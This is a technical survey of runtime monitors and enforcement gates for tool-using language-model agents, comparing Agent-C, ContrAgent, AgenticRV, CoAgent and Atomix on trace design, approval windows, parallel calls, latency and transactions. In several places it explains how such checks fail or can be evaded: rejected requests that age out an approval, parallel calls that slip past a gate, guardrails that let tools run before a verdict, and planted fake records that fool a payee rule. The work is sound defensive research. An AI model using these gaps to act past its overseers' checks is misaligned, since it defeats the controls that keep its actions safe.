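A shield for a robot can treat each move as a single action, but an AI agent's action takes several steps. The agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" or "refund a payment". The model writes a request, other software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as input for its next step. A monitor could read the call at several points in this process, and different facts are available at each.

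### The moments of a tool call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the tool-call cycle. Software extracts a call from the model's text, the tool runs and changes its data, and the output becomes part of the model's next input. A monitor that can block calls adds a check before the tool runs. The table follows a customer-service agent trying to refund an order.

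| Moment | Facts that become available | A rule that a monitor can now decide |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | the tool and its arguments | no refund exceeds 100 euros |
| Checked | the tools' data just before the call | refunds go to the original payment method |
| Dispatched | the request has gone to the tool | at most three refund requests per order reach the tool |
| Completed | the output and the changed data | the output contains no other customer's details |
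| Returned | what the model now has in its input | the agent confirms a refund only after receiving the result |

A monitor can't check a rule about a tool call's output until the tool has run, but it can then still keep the output from the model. Withholding the output is enough if an order lookup returns another customer's address, but it doesn't reverse a refund. A call that never returns is ambiguous, because the tool may have finished before the connection failed.

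### How four systems divide a call into steps

How a recorder turns these moments into a log can decide the verdict. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of an agent that acquires a file and delegates the work on it to a second agent. The rule forbids acquiring a file twice without a release in between. The same run complies if the log places the first agent's release before the second agent starts, and violates the rule if the log places that release after the second agent finishes.

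Kamath and colleagues' monitor is called Agent-C, and Ferrando's is called AgenticRV. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, and *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works with probabilities. All four can check a tool call before it runs, but they record the call differently.

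| Monitor | One step stands for | Information used in the check | A rejected call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | a tool call, with its output added later | earlier calls and the tools' data just before this one | does not enter the trace |
| ContrAgent | an agent action, with its result added later | the session so far, updated for the proposed call | disappears from the trace |
| AgenticRV, as tested | a request or a successful completion | the current request and earlier events | stays in the trace as a request |
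| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | a tool call | the predicted state after the call | leaves the recorded state unchanged |

Agent-C's facts about the tools' data are pre-state labels, which describe the data before the tool runs. Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else changes the data in the meantime. Otherwise, the facts could be out of date by the time the tool runs. Rules can also refer to the outputs of earlier calls. For example, one rule lets the agent look up an order only if an earlier call identified the user by email and returned the order's owner.

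Agent-C rejects rules that refer to the output of the call it is checking or of any later call. An engineer can therefore require that every "open" is followed by a "close" of the same file, but not that the close succeeds, so a close that returns an error still satisfies the rule.

When a proposed call would break a rule, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. If the model keeps failing, Agent-C records an error message as a separate tool call. This extra event doesn't affect Agent-C's temporal rules, which concern only the order of calls, but it would change the result of a rule that counts steps.

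Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The table shows how often agents followed the policy, and how often they both followed it and completed the task.

| Model | Kept to the policy, alone | With Agent-C | Completed the task within the policy, alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
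| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The perfect scores are expected from a monitor that blocks every call its rules forbid, if those rules match the written policy. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, because blocking calls could easily have reduced the number completed. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 34 tasks in which the user tries to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a monitor caused harm in more than 20% of the shop tasks, while agents with Agent-C never did.

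ContrAgent gives each of the agent's actions, including messages, one position. When a tool returns, ContrAgent adds the result to the call's existing position, so the operator X refers to the agent's next action. Suppose the agent must send a confirmation right after every refund, written as G(refund → X confirmation). This formula works as intended in ContrAgent. But if requests and completions are separate steps, as in AgenticRV, the step after a refund request is normally the completion of that refund, so every successful refund violates the formula.

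Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which requires agents in seven customer-service domains to follow operating procedures. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
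| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

In another test, on recorded conversations from τ²-bench, a rule about simultaneous actions strongly affected the scores. The benchmark's policies forbid an agent to message the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 did so in 97–99% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as successful. When Xiao and colleagues required four successful attempts at a task without any violation, Claude 3.7 scored 0% in all three domains. Without this rule, it scored 59%, 26% and 19%. A monitor could not detect this violation from a log that records messages and calls as separate steps but doesn't mark where turns begin and end.

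To enforce a limit on results, such as "no withdrawal may leave an account overdrawn", a monitor needs the state after the call, but it has to allow or block the call before it runs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore have the monitor predict that state. A function Δ takes the current state s and the proposed call t and gives the predicted state s′ = Δ(s, t), which the monitor checks against the policy. If the policy forbids s′, the monitor blocks the call and keeps s. Otherwise the tool runs and the monitor adopts s′ as its current state. Because s′ is a prediction, the monitor's state can be wrong if the tool behaves unexpectedly.

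Their predictions can be probabilities. Suppose an agent uses a tool to remove personal data from file A, merges the result with file B, and wants to send the merged file to an outsider. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, the removal tool has a 10% chance of failing, and file B has a 20% chance of containing sensitive data. If these events are independent, the chance that sensitive data from A reaches the merged file is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the chance that the merged file contains sensitive data from either source is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%.

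But the events may be related. At worst, the tool fails only when A is sensitive and never when B is, which gives 10% + 20% = 30%. A monitor that blocks at 30% stops the file only if it uses this worst case. Calculating the worst case exactly takes too long for large examples, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues developed a faster method that never underestimates it.

The method was tested on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, with risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%. It blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and at least 98% of the runs it blocked did exceed it. A method that assumes independence caught only 60–70% of the risky runs on one benchmark and 79–92% on the other. The tests used randomly generated probabilities, so they measure how closely the method matches the exact calculation, not how many real leaks it would stop. The method also requires a model of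 every tool, which is rarely possible for agents that write and run their own programs.

### Approval within the last six steps

AgenticRV records an approval when the approval call completes, because a request for approval doesn't yet permit anything. It records a risky action when the agent requests it, because a later check could not prevent the action. In Ferrando's main experiment, each tool request the monitor checks is one step, and each successful completion is a separate step.

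Suppose a risky action needs an approval within the last six steps, written G(risky → O≤6 approval). The agent gets approval, makes three other successful calls (A, B and C), and then requests the risky action.

| Steps since the approval | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and completions count | approval completes | A requested | A completes | B requested | B completes | C requested | C completes | risky action requested |
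| Only actions count | approval | A | B | C | risky action | | | |

If the monitor counts both requests and completions as steps, the approval is seven steps old and the monitor blocks the action. It allows the action if it counts only actions, because the approval is then four steps old.

With n successful calls in between, the distance is 2n + 1 if the monitor counts requests and completions separately, and n + 1 if it counts actions. A limit of six therefore allows at most two calls in between when counting requests and completions, and five when counting actions. An engineer who moves a rule from actions to requests and completions should replace a limit of k with 2k − 1, so a limit of four becomes seven.

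This conversion is exact only if every call in between succeeds. ContrAgent removes a blocked call from the trace, so the call adds no steps. In AgenticRV, a blocked call adds one step because it has a request but no completion. An agent can therefore use up an approval in AgenticRV by making requests that the monitor rejects. If two successful calls come in between, the approval is five steps old, and two additional rejected requests make it seven steps old.

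Filtering also changes the count. If A and B only collect diagnostic data and the recorder drops their events, the approval is three steps old. If the recorder keeps only approvals and risky requests, the approval is one step old, however many calls came in between. Ferrando therefore requires engineers to recheck whether the trace is sufficient for the rule whenever they change which events the monitor receives.

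Dropping irrelevant events is harmless if the rule accepts an approval from any earlier time, as Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. It is also harmless if the rule sets a time limit in minutes or hours, as long as the remaining events keep their original timestamps.

The best unit for the limit depends on why approvals expire. If they expire because the system may have changed since somebody approved the action, the monitor should count completed changes and ignore diagnostic calls. If they expire because people's decisions go out of date, a limit in minutes fits better, since an agent can make six calls in a few seconds or spend an hour on one.

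### Attempts and effects

An attempt is an action the agent requested, and an effect is a change that took place. If a monitor blocks an unapproved repair, there was an attempt but no effect. The agent has violated the rule "never request an unapproved repair" but not the rule "no unapproved repair takes place".

A monitor for a safety property normally never leaves its violation state. Suppose such a monitor reads attempted tool calls, and an enforcer blocks every request while the monitor is in that state. The agent requests a repair without approval, and the enforcer blocks it. The agent then obtains approval and requests the repair again. The enforcer blocks this valid request too, and every request after it. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour and points out that the blocking is not evidence that the later requests are unsafe. Fail-stop behaviour can still be the right design if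 a single forbidden request should end the task.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared two ways of enforcing procedures on seven language models. The first blocked a forbidden call and warned the model, but let the same call through if the model repeated it. This improved compliance for five models. The second ended the run after three violations of the same rule. For four models, it gave the lowest compliance of all settings, including no enforcement. This is partly because the compliance score also penalizes required calls that were never made, so a run that ends early loses points even if it avoids further violations.

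Resetting the monitor after each rejection would let the agent continue but also erase approvals and revocations that still matter. Ferrando instead drops the "always" from the formula and checks at each step whether the current request is permitted, given the history. Let u be the sequence of effects so far and x the effect that the agent requests. The monitor allows x if u followed by x obeys the rule. A blocked request leaves u unchanged, so it can't cause later requests to be rejected.

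ContrAgent gets a similar result by removing rejected calls from its trace. But the trace then can't support rules about attempts, such as one that alerts a person after three forbidden refund requests. For such rules, an engineer needs a second trace that keeps the rejected calls.

An agent may not try again after a block, even when the monitor allows it. In the healthcare tasks of SOPBench, ContrAgent lowered the share of permitted tasks completed from 90% to 83%. Xiao and colleagues found that the agent had received the message explaining the block and could have tried again, but did not.

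### Tests with missing and merged information

Ferrando tested AgenticRV on the workflow of an agent that responds to computer incidents. It collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint of the system, repairs it and sends a report to outsiders. Two monitors ran side by side. Reelay, an existing tool for temporal rules, checked at each step that

(repair → O≤6 approval ∧ O≤3 checkpoint) ∧ (report → ¬secret).

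Reelay received the fact "secret" as input and had no access to the report. The other monitor read the report's text and destination but had no information about approvals. Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences of calls containing six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones.

| Monitors switched on | Unsafe requests that went through | Safe requests that were stopped |
|---|---|---|
| neither | all 6 | none of 28 |
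| just Reelay | 2 of 6 | none of 28 |
| just the report monitor | 2 of 6 | none of 28 |
| Reelay and the report monitor | none of 6 | none of 28 |

Reelay missed a report to a forbidden destination and a secret report that the "secret" fact wrongly marked as harmless. The report monitor missed a repair without approval and one whose approval was too old. After a rejection, the monitors still allowed valid requests.

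The outdated approval was seven steps old, as in the example with three calls. If the trace had counted only actions, the approval would have been recent enough, and Ferrando would have had to classify the request as safe. The limits of six and three steps are illustrative and aren't based on the needs of real incident teams.

In a second experiment, part of the workflow ran in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and the reports went out through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Each incident report needed an approval for the same incident. Seven more scripted sequences contained six unsafe reports and two safe ones. Both monitors were active throughout, and only the information that reached Reelay changed.

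| What Reelay received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and MCP events, separated by incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the incident's identity | 1 | 0 |
| Only MCP events, separated by incident | 0 | 2 |

Without the identities, Reelay allowed a report on the wrong incident. With only MCP events, it blocked both legitimate reports because it never received the approvals, which took place in LangGraph. The formula and the monitoring tool stayed the same, so the missing information alone caused both kinds of error.

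Ferrando also compared Reelay with an independent program to check whether Reelay computes the repair-and-report rule correctly. Each step could be one of six things: a completed approval, a completed checkpoint, a repair request, a public report, a secret report or something neutral. There are 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,554 traces of one to four steps. The two programs gave the same verdict at every step of every trace, 5,910 verdicts in all.

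In a trace of four steps, an approval or checkpoint can be at most three steps old, so neither can expire. Another test therefore varied the approval's age from one to eight steps and the checkpoint's age from one to five. In all 35 possible combinations, Reelay allowed the repair exactly when both were recent enough. These tests are good evidence that the monitor is not buggy, but both programs received traces already divided into steps, so the tests did not check whether that division suits the rule.

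Both experiments used short sequences written for the purpose, so the results show how errors arise but not how often they would occur in practice. Ferrando also ran the workflow four times with a small language model choosing the actions, and the monitor behaved as intended each time. In all these tests the agent made one request at a time, so the problems of overlapping calls did not arise.

### What recorded traces leave out

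Even a well-chosen rule works only if the trace contains the facts it mentions. Kekatos and colleagues examined this with recorded runs from existing benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in emails and other data that the agent reads. STAC contains chains in which each call looks harmless but the chain ends in harm. R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

Five general rules each required earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or transferring money. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the STAC chains, but also 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs. Four monitoring programs, one of them with a formally verified algorithm, flagged exactly the same STAC chains, so a bug in the monitor probably didn't cause the errors.

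The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals, so each rule flags every action of the kind it covers. A list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts. The table shows how many runs or records contain each type of information.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
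| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none |
| Structured state | none | none | none |

Better recording alone would not fix the missing approvals. An AgentDojo user sends only one message, at the start, and so cannot approve anything later. STAC users send more messages, but Kekatos and colleagues found permission before the harmful step in only 0.6% of chains. In τ-bench, where the policy requires agents to ask before making changes, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations contained permission before a change.

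ContrAgent did much better on AgentDojo, where it reduced the attack success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. But its rules also used the benchmark's reference solutions to work out which recipients were legitimate for each task. A monitor in a real deployment would need another source for this information.

Some rules can use the information that the traces do contain. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule about bank transfers with one that flags a transfer only when the payee doesn't appear in earlier account data. Detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%, and the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44% to 24%, though there were only 25 harmless runs.

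An attacker can defeat this rule by planting a line that looks like an account record and names the attacker as a payee. When this was tested, 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged passed. Kekatos and colleagues prevented this by trusting a payee only if the name came back as the result of a lookup that the agent itself had requested. None of the tested attacks then evaded the rule, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The fix requires a trace that connects each result to its request. ContrAgent's trace stores both at the same position, but a log that records them as separate events needs an identifier to link them.

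Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the time, an identifier for the approval, and the state before and after. Recording both states would let a rule's author choose between pre-state and post-state labels afterward. The list has no separate field for whether an event is a request, a rejection or a completed call, so the same approval could be four steps old in one log and seven in another, even if both logs contain all twelve fields.

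## Overlapping tool calls and verdicts that arrive late

Agents can request several tool calls at once, and some checks take longer than the actions they evaluate. Either can cause a monitor to fail even when it has the right formula and a complete trace.

### Four conditions for prevention

Ferrando proves that a gate in front of an agent's tools prevents every violation if four conditions hold. As before, u is the sequence of effects so far, and x is the effect the agent requests. L is the set of permitted sequences of effects. It contains the empty sequence and every prefix of each sequence in the set.

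1. Every effect passes through a gate that can hold it back.
2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate checks x against the effects that have really taken place.
3. The gate rejects x whenever ux, meaning u followed by x, is not in L.
4. If the gate rejects a request or the check fails, the effect does not happen.

The proof is by induction. The sequence of effects, u, starts empty, and the empty sequence is in L. A blocked request leaves u unchanged. If the gate releases x, then ux is in L, and ux becomes the new sequence of effects because nothing else happens in the meantime. The sequence of effects therefore stays in L.

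The first condition fails if the agent can change a database from a command line that the gate doesn't cover. The third fails if the monitor lacks a fact that the rule depends on. Whether the fourth holds often depends on how the system is set to handle checks that time out. A "fail-open" system lets the action through, while a "fail-closed" system blocks it.

Parallel calls break the second condition. Suppose each approval permits one repair, and an agent with one unused approval requests repairs A and B at the same time.

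| Time | Repair A | Repair B | Unused approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | gate finds an approval and allows A | | 1 |
| 1 ms | | gate finds an approval and allows B | 1 |
| 20 ms | completes | | 0 |
| 25 ms | | completes without an approval | 0 |

The gate established that uA and uB are each permitted, but the effects are uAB, which it never checked. A snapshot check makes the same mistake when it approves two payments against one balance. Ferrando points out that an ordered log is not enough to prevent this. Even if the log has every event in the right order, a monitor reading it will report the violation at 25 ms, after B has happened.

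One remedy is to treat each check and its effect as a single unit, so that the gate doesn't check B until A has completed or failed. This gives up the speed of parallel calls. Ferrando also accepts an argument specific to the rule. In this example, the monitor could count the approval as used when it releases A, so the check of B would find none left. That works for a rule that only counts, but not for one that forbids repairs after the owner has withdrawn permission, because the withdrawal may complete before a repair that the gate has already released.

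### Several calls at one step

Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, a paper from Salesforce's AI laboratory about agents that search the web, give a notation for parallel calls. In an ordinary trace, step t is a triple (Rₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ): the model reasons, makes one call and receives its output. With m parallel calls, the step becomes

(Rₜ, {Aₜ⁽¹⁾, …, Aₜ⁽ᵐ⁾}, {Oₜ⁽¹⁾, …, Oₜ⁽ᵐ⁾}).

The curly brackets denote sets, which have no order. The model chooses all m calls before it receives any of their outputs, so no call can depend on another's result.

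If a recorder merges a step with overlapping tool calls into one label, you can't tell from the log whether a risky action ran before its approval. The same problem occurs when log entries share a timestamp.

Developers still have good reasons to use parallel calls. On 100 difficult search tasks, GPT-5 with one call per step answered 66% correctly and took 1,523 seconds on average. With three calls per step, it answered 68% correctly in 904 seconds, and the cost fell by 36%. These agents only searched and read web pages, so the order of their calls could do little harm, but parallel calls are riskier for an agent that issues refunds.

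### How many actions come before a verdict

Suppose a monitor lets actions run while it checks them. If the agent performs r actions per second and a check takes d seconds, the agent can complete about r × d more actions before the verdict on the first one arrives.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) reports an average of 1.70 seconds between two related tool calls in a simulated Slack workspace. Combining the calls into one tool, so that the model no longer reasoned between them, cut the gap to 0.07 seconds.

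Checks vary widely in speed. On AgentDojo, Xiao and colleagues measured a median of 0.16 ms per call for ContrAgent, with 99% of checks taking less than 1 ms. They put the overhead of three model-based defences at roughly 50, 100 and 500 ms. In AgenticRV, a guarded tool call takes 0.30 ms without a monitor, 0.57 ms with one and 1.17 ms with eight. Those monitors return an answer immediately without evaluating a rule, so the figures cover only the surrounding software.

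The table gives r × d for these checks and for a person who needs a minute. The last column represents about 170 agents sharing one monitored system, each taking 0.6 actions per second.

| Check | Time d | 0.6 actions per second | 14 per second | 100 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent, median | 0.16 ms | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.02 |
| AgenticRV, eight trivial monitors | 1.17 ms | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
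| Classifier | 50 ms | 0.03 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Model-based guardrail | 100 ms | 0.06 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Language model as filter | 500 ms | 0.3 | 7 | 50 |
| Person | 60 s | 36 | 840 | 6,000 |

Even when the value is below one, the monitor can finish too late to stop the action it is judging. If a tool sends a message in 20 ms and the classifier takes 50 ms, the tool will have sent the message before the classifier finishes, however slowly the agent works.

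Average rates also hide bursts. The search agent with three calls per step averaged at most about 0.1 calls per second, so r × d is at most about 0.05 for a half-second check. But the three calls start together, and all of them can finish before the first verdict arrives. For an agent that can start b calls at once, b + r × d is a better estimate.

A monitor that judges one action at a time falls behind if the agent's actions per second (r) multiplied by the seconds each check takes (d) is greater than one. At 14 actions per second and half a second per check, the verdict on the tenth action arrives after 5 seconds, by which time the agent has performed about 70 actions. Running several judges at once prevents this backlog, but each verdict still takes half a second.

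If the monitor instead blocks each call until its check finishes, no action runs before its verdict, but the agent has to wait. A half-second check lengthens the interval between calls from 1.70 to 2.20 seconds, or 29%. ContrAgent's median check lengthens the same interval by about 0.01%. Whole tasks in SOPBench took a median of 1.96 seconds without protection. ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds to that, and a language model that judged every call added 1.34 seconds.

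So when an automaton can decide a rule, latency is hardly a reason to let an agent act before the verdict arrives. Latency does matter for rules about meaning, such as whether an email reveals a trade secret, because they may need a slower judge.

### When a guardrail runs beside the agent

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers choose between these two arrangements. An "input guardrail" checks the user's request and stops the run with an error if it finds a problem. The guardrail and the agent start at the same time by default, according to *Guardrails*, OpenAI's guide to the JavaScript version, so the agent may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers. If the developer sets `runInParallel` to false, the agent doesn't start until the guardrail has finished.

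With the default setting, a guardrail can reach the right verdict and still fail to prevent a violation, because the agent can act before the verdict arrives. Some users expected the agent to wait. In *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, the GitHub user rach (2025) proposed a change to the Python version, giving the example of an agent with file system access that might delete a file before a guardrail against deletion had finished.

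A maintainer closed the proposal because the behaviour was intended and documented, and suggested running the check in separate code before starting the agent. When rach asked for the reason, the maintainer cited latency, since the agent has already made progress if the guardrail doesn't trigger. Another user filed a bug report after tools ran even though a guardrail had triggered, and gave "No tools should be called" as the expected behaviour. Both users assumed that the agent couldn't act until the guardrail check had passed, and nothing in the wording of a rule like "don't delete files" would have corrected that assumption. Two complaints don't show how common the misunderstanding was.

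Blocking on an input guardrail adds little delay because the guardrail runs only once, on the user's first message. If a run takes 60 seconds and the guardrail takes half a second, the parallel setting saves at most half a second. OpenAI's more recent *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and its code example uses blocking.

A blocking input guardrail still can't check the tool calls that the agent chooses later. The SDK has tool guardrails for these, which run before and after each call. They cover functions that the developer defines as tools, but not the built-in tools for shell commands, computer control and file patches. An agent with a shell can therefore cause effects that no tool guardrail checks. OpenAI advises developers to put checks next to the tool that causes the side effect, and to require human approval for sensitive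 actions, which pauses the run before the tool executes.

Checks that run in parallel can also interfere with one another. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns of wrong results when a check alters the input. For example, if one check removes card numbers while another searches for them, the search result depends on whether the second check receives the original text or the edited text.

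### Changes between check and use

A verdict can arrive in time and still be out of date if something changes between the check and the action. The same can happen with an agent's own checks. For example, an agent may find a free slot in a calendar and book it two seconds later, after somebody else has taken it.

To find out how often tasks leave room for this, Lilienthal and Hong selected the 66 suitable tasks, out of 97 in AgentDojo, that need at least two tool calls. They checked by hand whether a later call relies on something an earlier call has read, and found that it does in 56 tasks. These are opportunities for a harmful change, not cases where one occurred.

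Combining two calls into one tool shortens the gap in which a record can change between them, from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tests. If other people change the relevant record at random, once a minute on average, the chance of a change during the gap falls from 2.8% to 0.12%. This calculation doesn't apply to someone who can choose when to make the change. Combining calls also works only if the decision made between them is simple enough to write into the tool.

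Automatic detection worked poorly. Lilienthal and Hong had GPT-4o label risky pairs of tools from their descriptions, and an automaton then watched for those pairs. It found 25% of the risky sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The researchers had used the user's request in their own labelling, but the tool descriptions didn't include it. Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky plans reduced their number only from 55 to 53.

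With all three measures together, the share of executed runs that contained a gap fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight to about five of the 66. That is a small difference in a small sample. The agent also used GPT-4o, an old model now, so the timings may not fit current agents. But a better model doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can't tell by reasoning about a calendar entry that somebody changed it afterwards.

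### What serialisability promises

A gate that handles one call at a time doesn't protect a longer task in which an agent reads something, plans and then writes. Databases have the same problem, and the standard solution is serialisability. Simultaneous tasks are serialisable if their outcome matches that of running them one at a time in some order.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a run that fails this test. A faulty update had left three services on a server cluster with a bad software version. Agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of the services, with the same version as the original.

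| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| start | A lists the services that need repair |
| 4.5 s | B reads the original's version, which is still the bad one |
| 6.1 s | B creates the copy with the bad version |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services on its list |

Both agents reported success, but the copy kept the bad version. Running the agents one at a time, in either order, would have prevented this. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had gone first, A would have found the copy and repaired it too.

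The standard test for such conflicts draws an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first agent's operation must come before a conflicting operation by the second. A made its list before B created the copy, so one arrow leads from A to B. B read the version before A changed it, so another leads from B to A. A run is serialisable if its arrows form no cycle, but these two form one. A gate that judged each call separately would have had no reason to reject any of them, because every call was reasonable when it ran.

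Serialisability guarantees that the outcome matches that of some serial order, but that order may still break the rule. Suppose a company must not pay a supplier after withdrawing the supplier's approval, and one agent pays while another withdraws the approval. Both orders are serial, but only "pay, withdraw" complies. In the example with two repairs and one approval, both orders are violations. Lyu and colleagues assume that the agents' tasks make sense in every serial order and attribute any failure of this assumption to the specification.

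If each agent, running alone from a permitted state, would end in a permitted state, then a serialisable run that starts in a permitted state also ends in one. This is because the result is the same as if the agents had run one after another, each leaving a permitted state for the next. The argument covers the states between one agent's work and the next, but not those that occur while one or more agents are working.

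### Letting agents repair conflicts

Databases usually enforce serialisability either by locking data while a piece of work uses it, or by letting everything run and repeating any work that conflicts. Both methods are slow for agents, which may spend minutes reasoning between a read and a write.

CoAgent instead gives each agent a rank at launch and steers the outcome towards that order:

- When an agent reads something, it receives the version that includes changes by earlier-ranked agents but not by later-ranked ones.
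- If an earlier-ranked agent then changes what a later-ranked agent has read, CoAgent notifies the later-ranked agent. Its language model decides whether the change matters and corrects only the affected actions.
- If a write arrives too late for its place in the order, CoAgent normally undoes the later-ranked writes, applies the late one and puts the others back.
- If a tool's effect cannot be undone, the call waits until all earlier-ranked agents have finished.

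In the example with the trial copy, CoAgent notified B after A's repair, and B corrected the version with a single call. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other.

Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten trials each.

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Tokens used, same comparison | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
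| No coordination | about 1.5× | about the same | only 13% of trials correct |
| Locks | 1.04× | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Repeating conflicting work | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | correctness about 5% lower |

In a deadlock, each agent waits for data that the other has locked. Agents often deadlock because they read widely before they write. CoAgent's errors came from five trials in which the model received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. The researchers designed the pairs to conflict, so the results don't show how often agents conflict in ordinary use. The method also requires every tool to declare what it reads and writes, which a general-purpose shell doesn't do.

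CoAgent's guarantee applies only once all agents have finished and handled their notifications. In the example, B's correction came 6.4 seconds after A's repair. A monitor that checks every state for a mismatch between original and copy reports a violation in that interval, while one that checks only the end of the run finds none. The first monitor is right if live traffic could reach the copy before the correction.

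A monitor beside CoAgent also has to check calls either by agent rank or by arrival time. Suppose nobody may edit an order after it is closed, and the agent that edits ranks before the agent that closes. If the edit arrives late, CoAgent reopens the order, applies the edit and closes it again. The edit complies by rank, but it arrives after the first closing, so a monitor that checks calls as they arrive may report a violation. Whether that is a false alarm depends on whether anyone acted on the closed order, for example by shipping it, before CoAgent reopened it.

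### Holding effects until the work is complete

Some actions should happen only if the rest of the job succeeds. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the agent can cancel the hotel, but nobody can recall the email.

Atomix groups such calls into a transaction, which it either commits, making all effects final, or aborts. It treats each effect according to its type:

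| Effect | Example | During the work | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| reversible | hotel reservation | happens at once | Atomix cancels it |
| can be stored | change to a local file | waits | Atomix discards it |
| irreversible | email or bank transfer | waits at a gate | Atomix discards it |

A transaction T has a number e(T) and a set R(T) of resources that it reads or changes, such as a particular order. Once all its calls have returned, T can take on no further reads or effects. It may commit when

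frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

A resource's frontier reaches e only after every transaction numbered below e that touches the resource has finished. Transactions that use different resources therefore don't wait for each other. If an earlier transaction has changed something that T read, Atomix aborts and retries T.

Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which an email should not have been sent, for instance because a tool had failed or information was outdated. Atomix sent none of these emails. A system that tried to reverse effects afterwards (compensation) sent 400, one that restored an earlier checkpoint and repeated the work sent 200, and one with no protection sent all 500. Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. In a control test with 500 emails that should have been sent, every method sent them all.

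In customer-service tasks where each call had a 30% chance of a fault, an agent using Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) cleanly. Restoring checkpoints achieved 16 (53%), and the other methods achieved between 0% and 7%. Atomix therefore improves on checkpoints more by preventing irreversible effects than by recovering from faults.

In a test where four agents worked on the same orders with a lock around each call, they still made about 4.9 conflicting changes per run, because they didn't hold the lock while planning. Atomix had none in 100 runs. Serialising individual calls is enough to prevent violations of a rule that the gate can check against past effects, but it doesn't keep an agent from acting on an outdated plan.

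Atomix depends on correct descriptions of the tools. When the researchers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong type, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Atomix also doesn't judge whether an action is permitted, although developers can add a check just before the commit, where a monitor would fit well. If a transaction contains two irreversible effects, Atomix has to release them one after the other, so the second can fail after the first is final.

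Delaying an effect can also cause the monitor to miss a violation. While an email waits at the gate, the agent is told that the email is queued, and its tool call counts as returned. Suppose the agent may close a ticket only after emailing the customer. A monitor that treats the returned call as proof of sending lets the agent close the ticket, even though the email hasn't been sent and Atomix may still discard it. The trace therefore needs separate events for queuing and sending.

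### Choosing a method for irreversible effects

Compensation is a poor choice for effects that cannot be undone, such as the 400 emails. Even when an effect can be reversed, compensation has costs, such as a cancellation fee, and other people may act on the effect before it is reversed. Compensation also cannot repair a breach of a rule that forbids the action itself, such as a ban on paying a certain supplier.

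Blocking is the simplest method when the information needed for the verdict already exists at the time of the request. It suits rules that limit the size of a refund or require an earlier approval, and automata can check such rules in about a millisecond. The gate still has to process calls one at a time if they affect each other's verdicts.

Delayed commitment is useful when the verdict depends on a later event, such as whether the flight booking succeeds. It also lets an agent continue while a slow judge or a person reviews an outgoing email. But the agent can't use the result of an effect that hasn't happened yet, so delay helps little if its next step depends on the recipient's reply.

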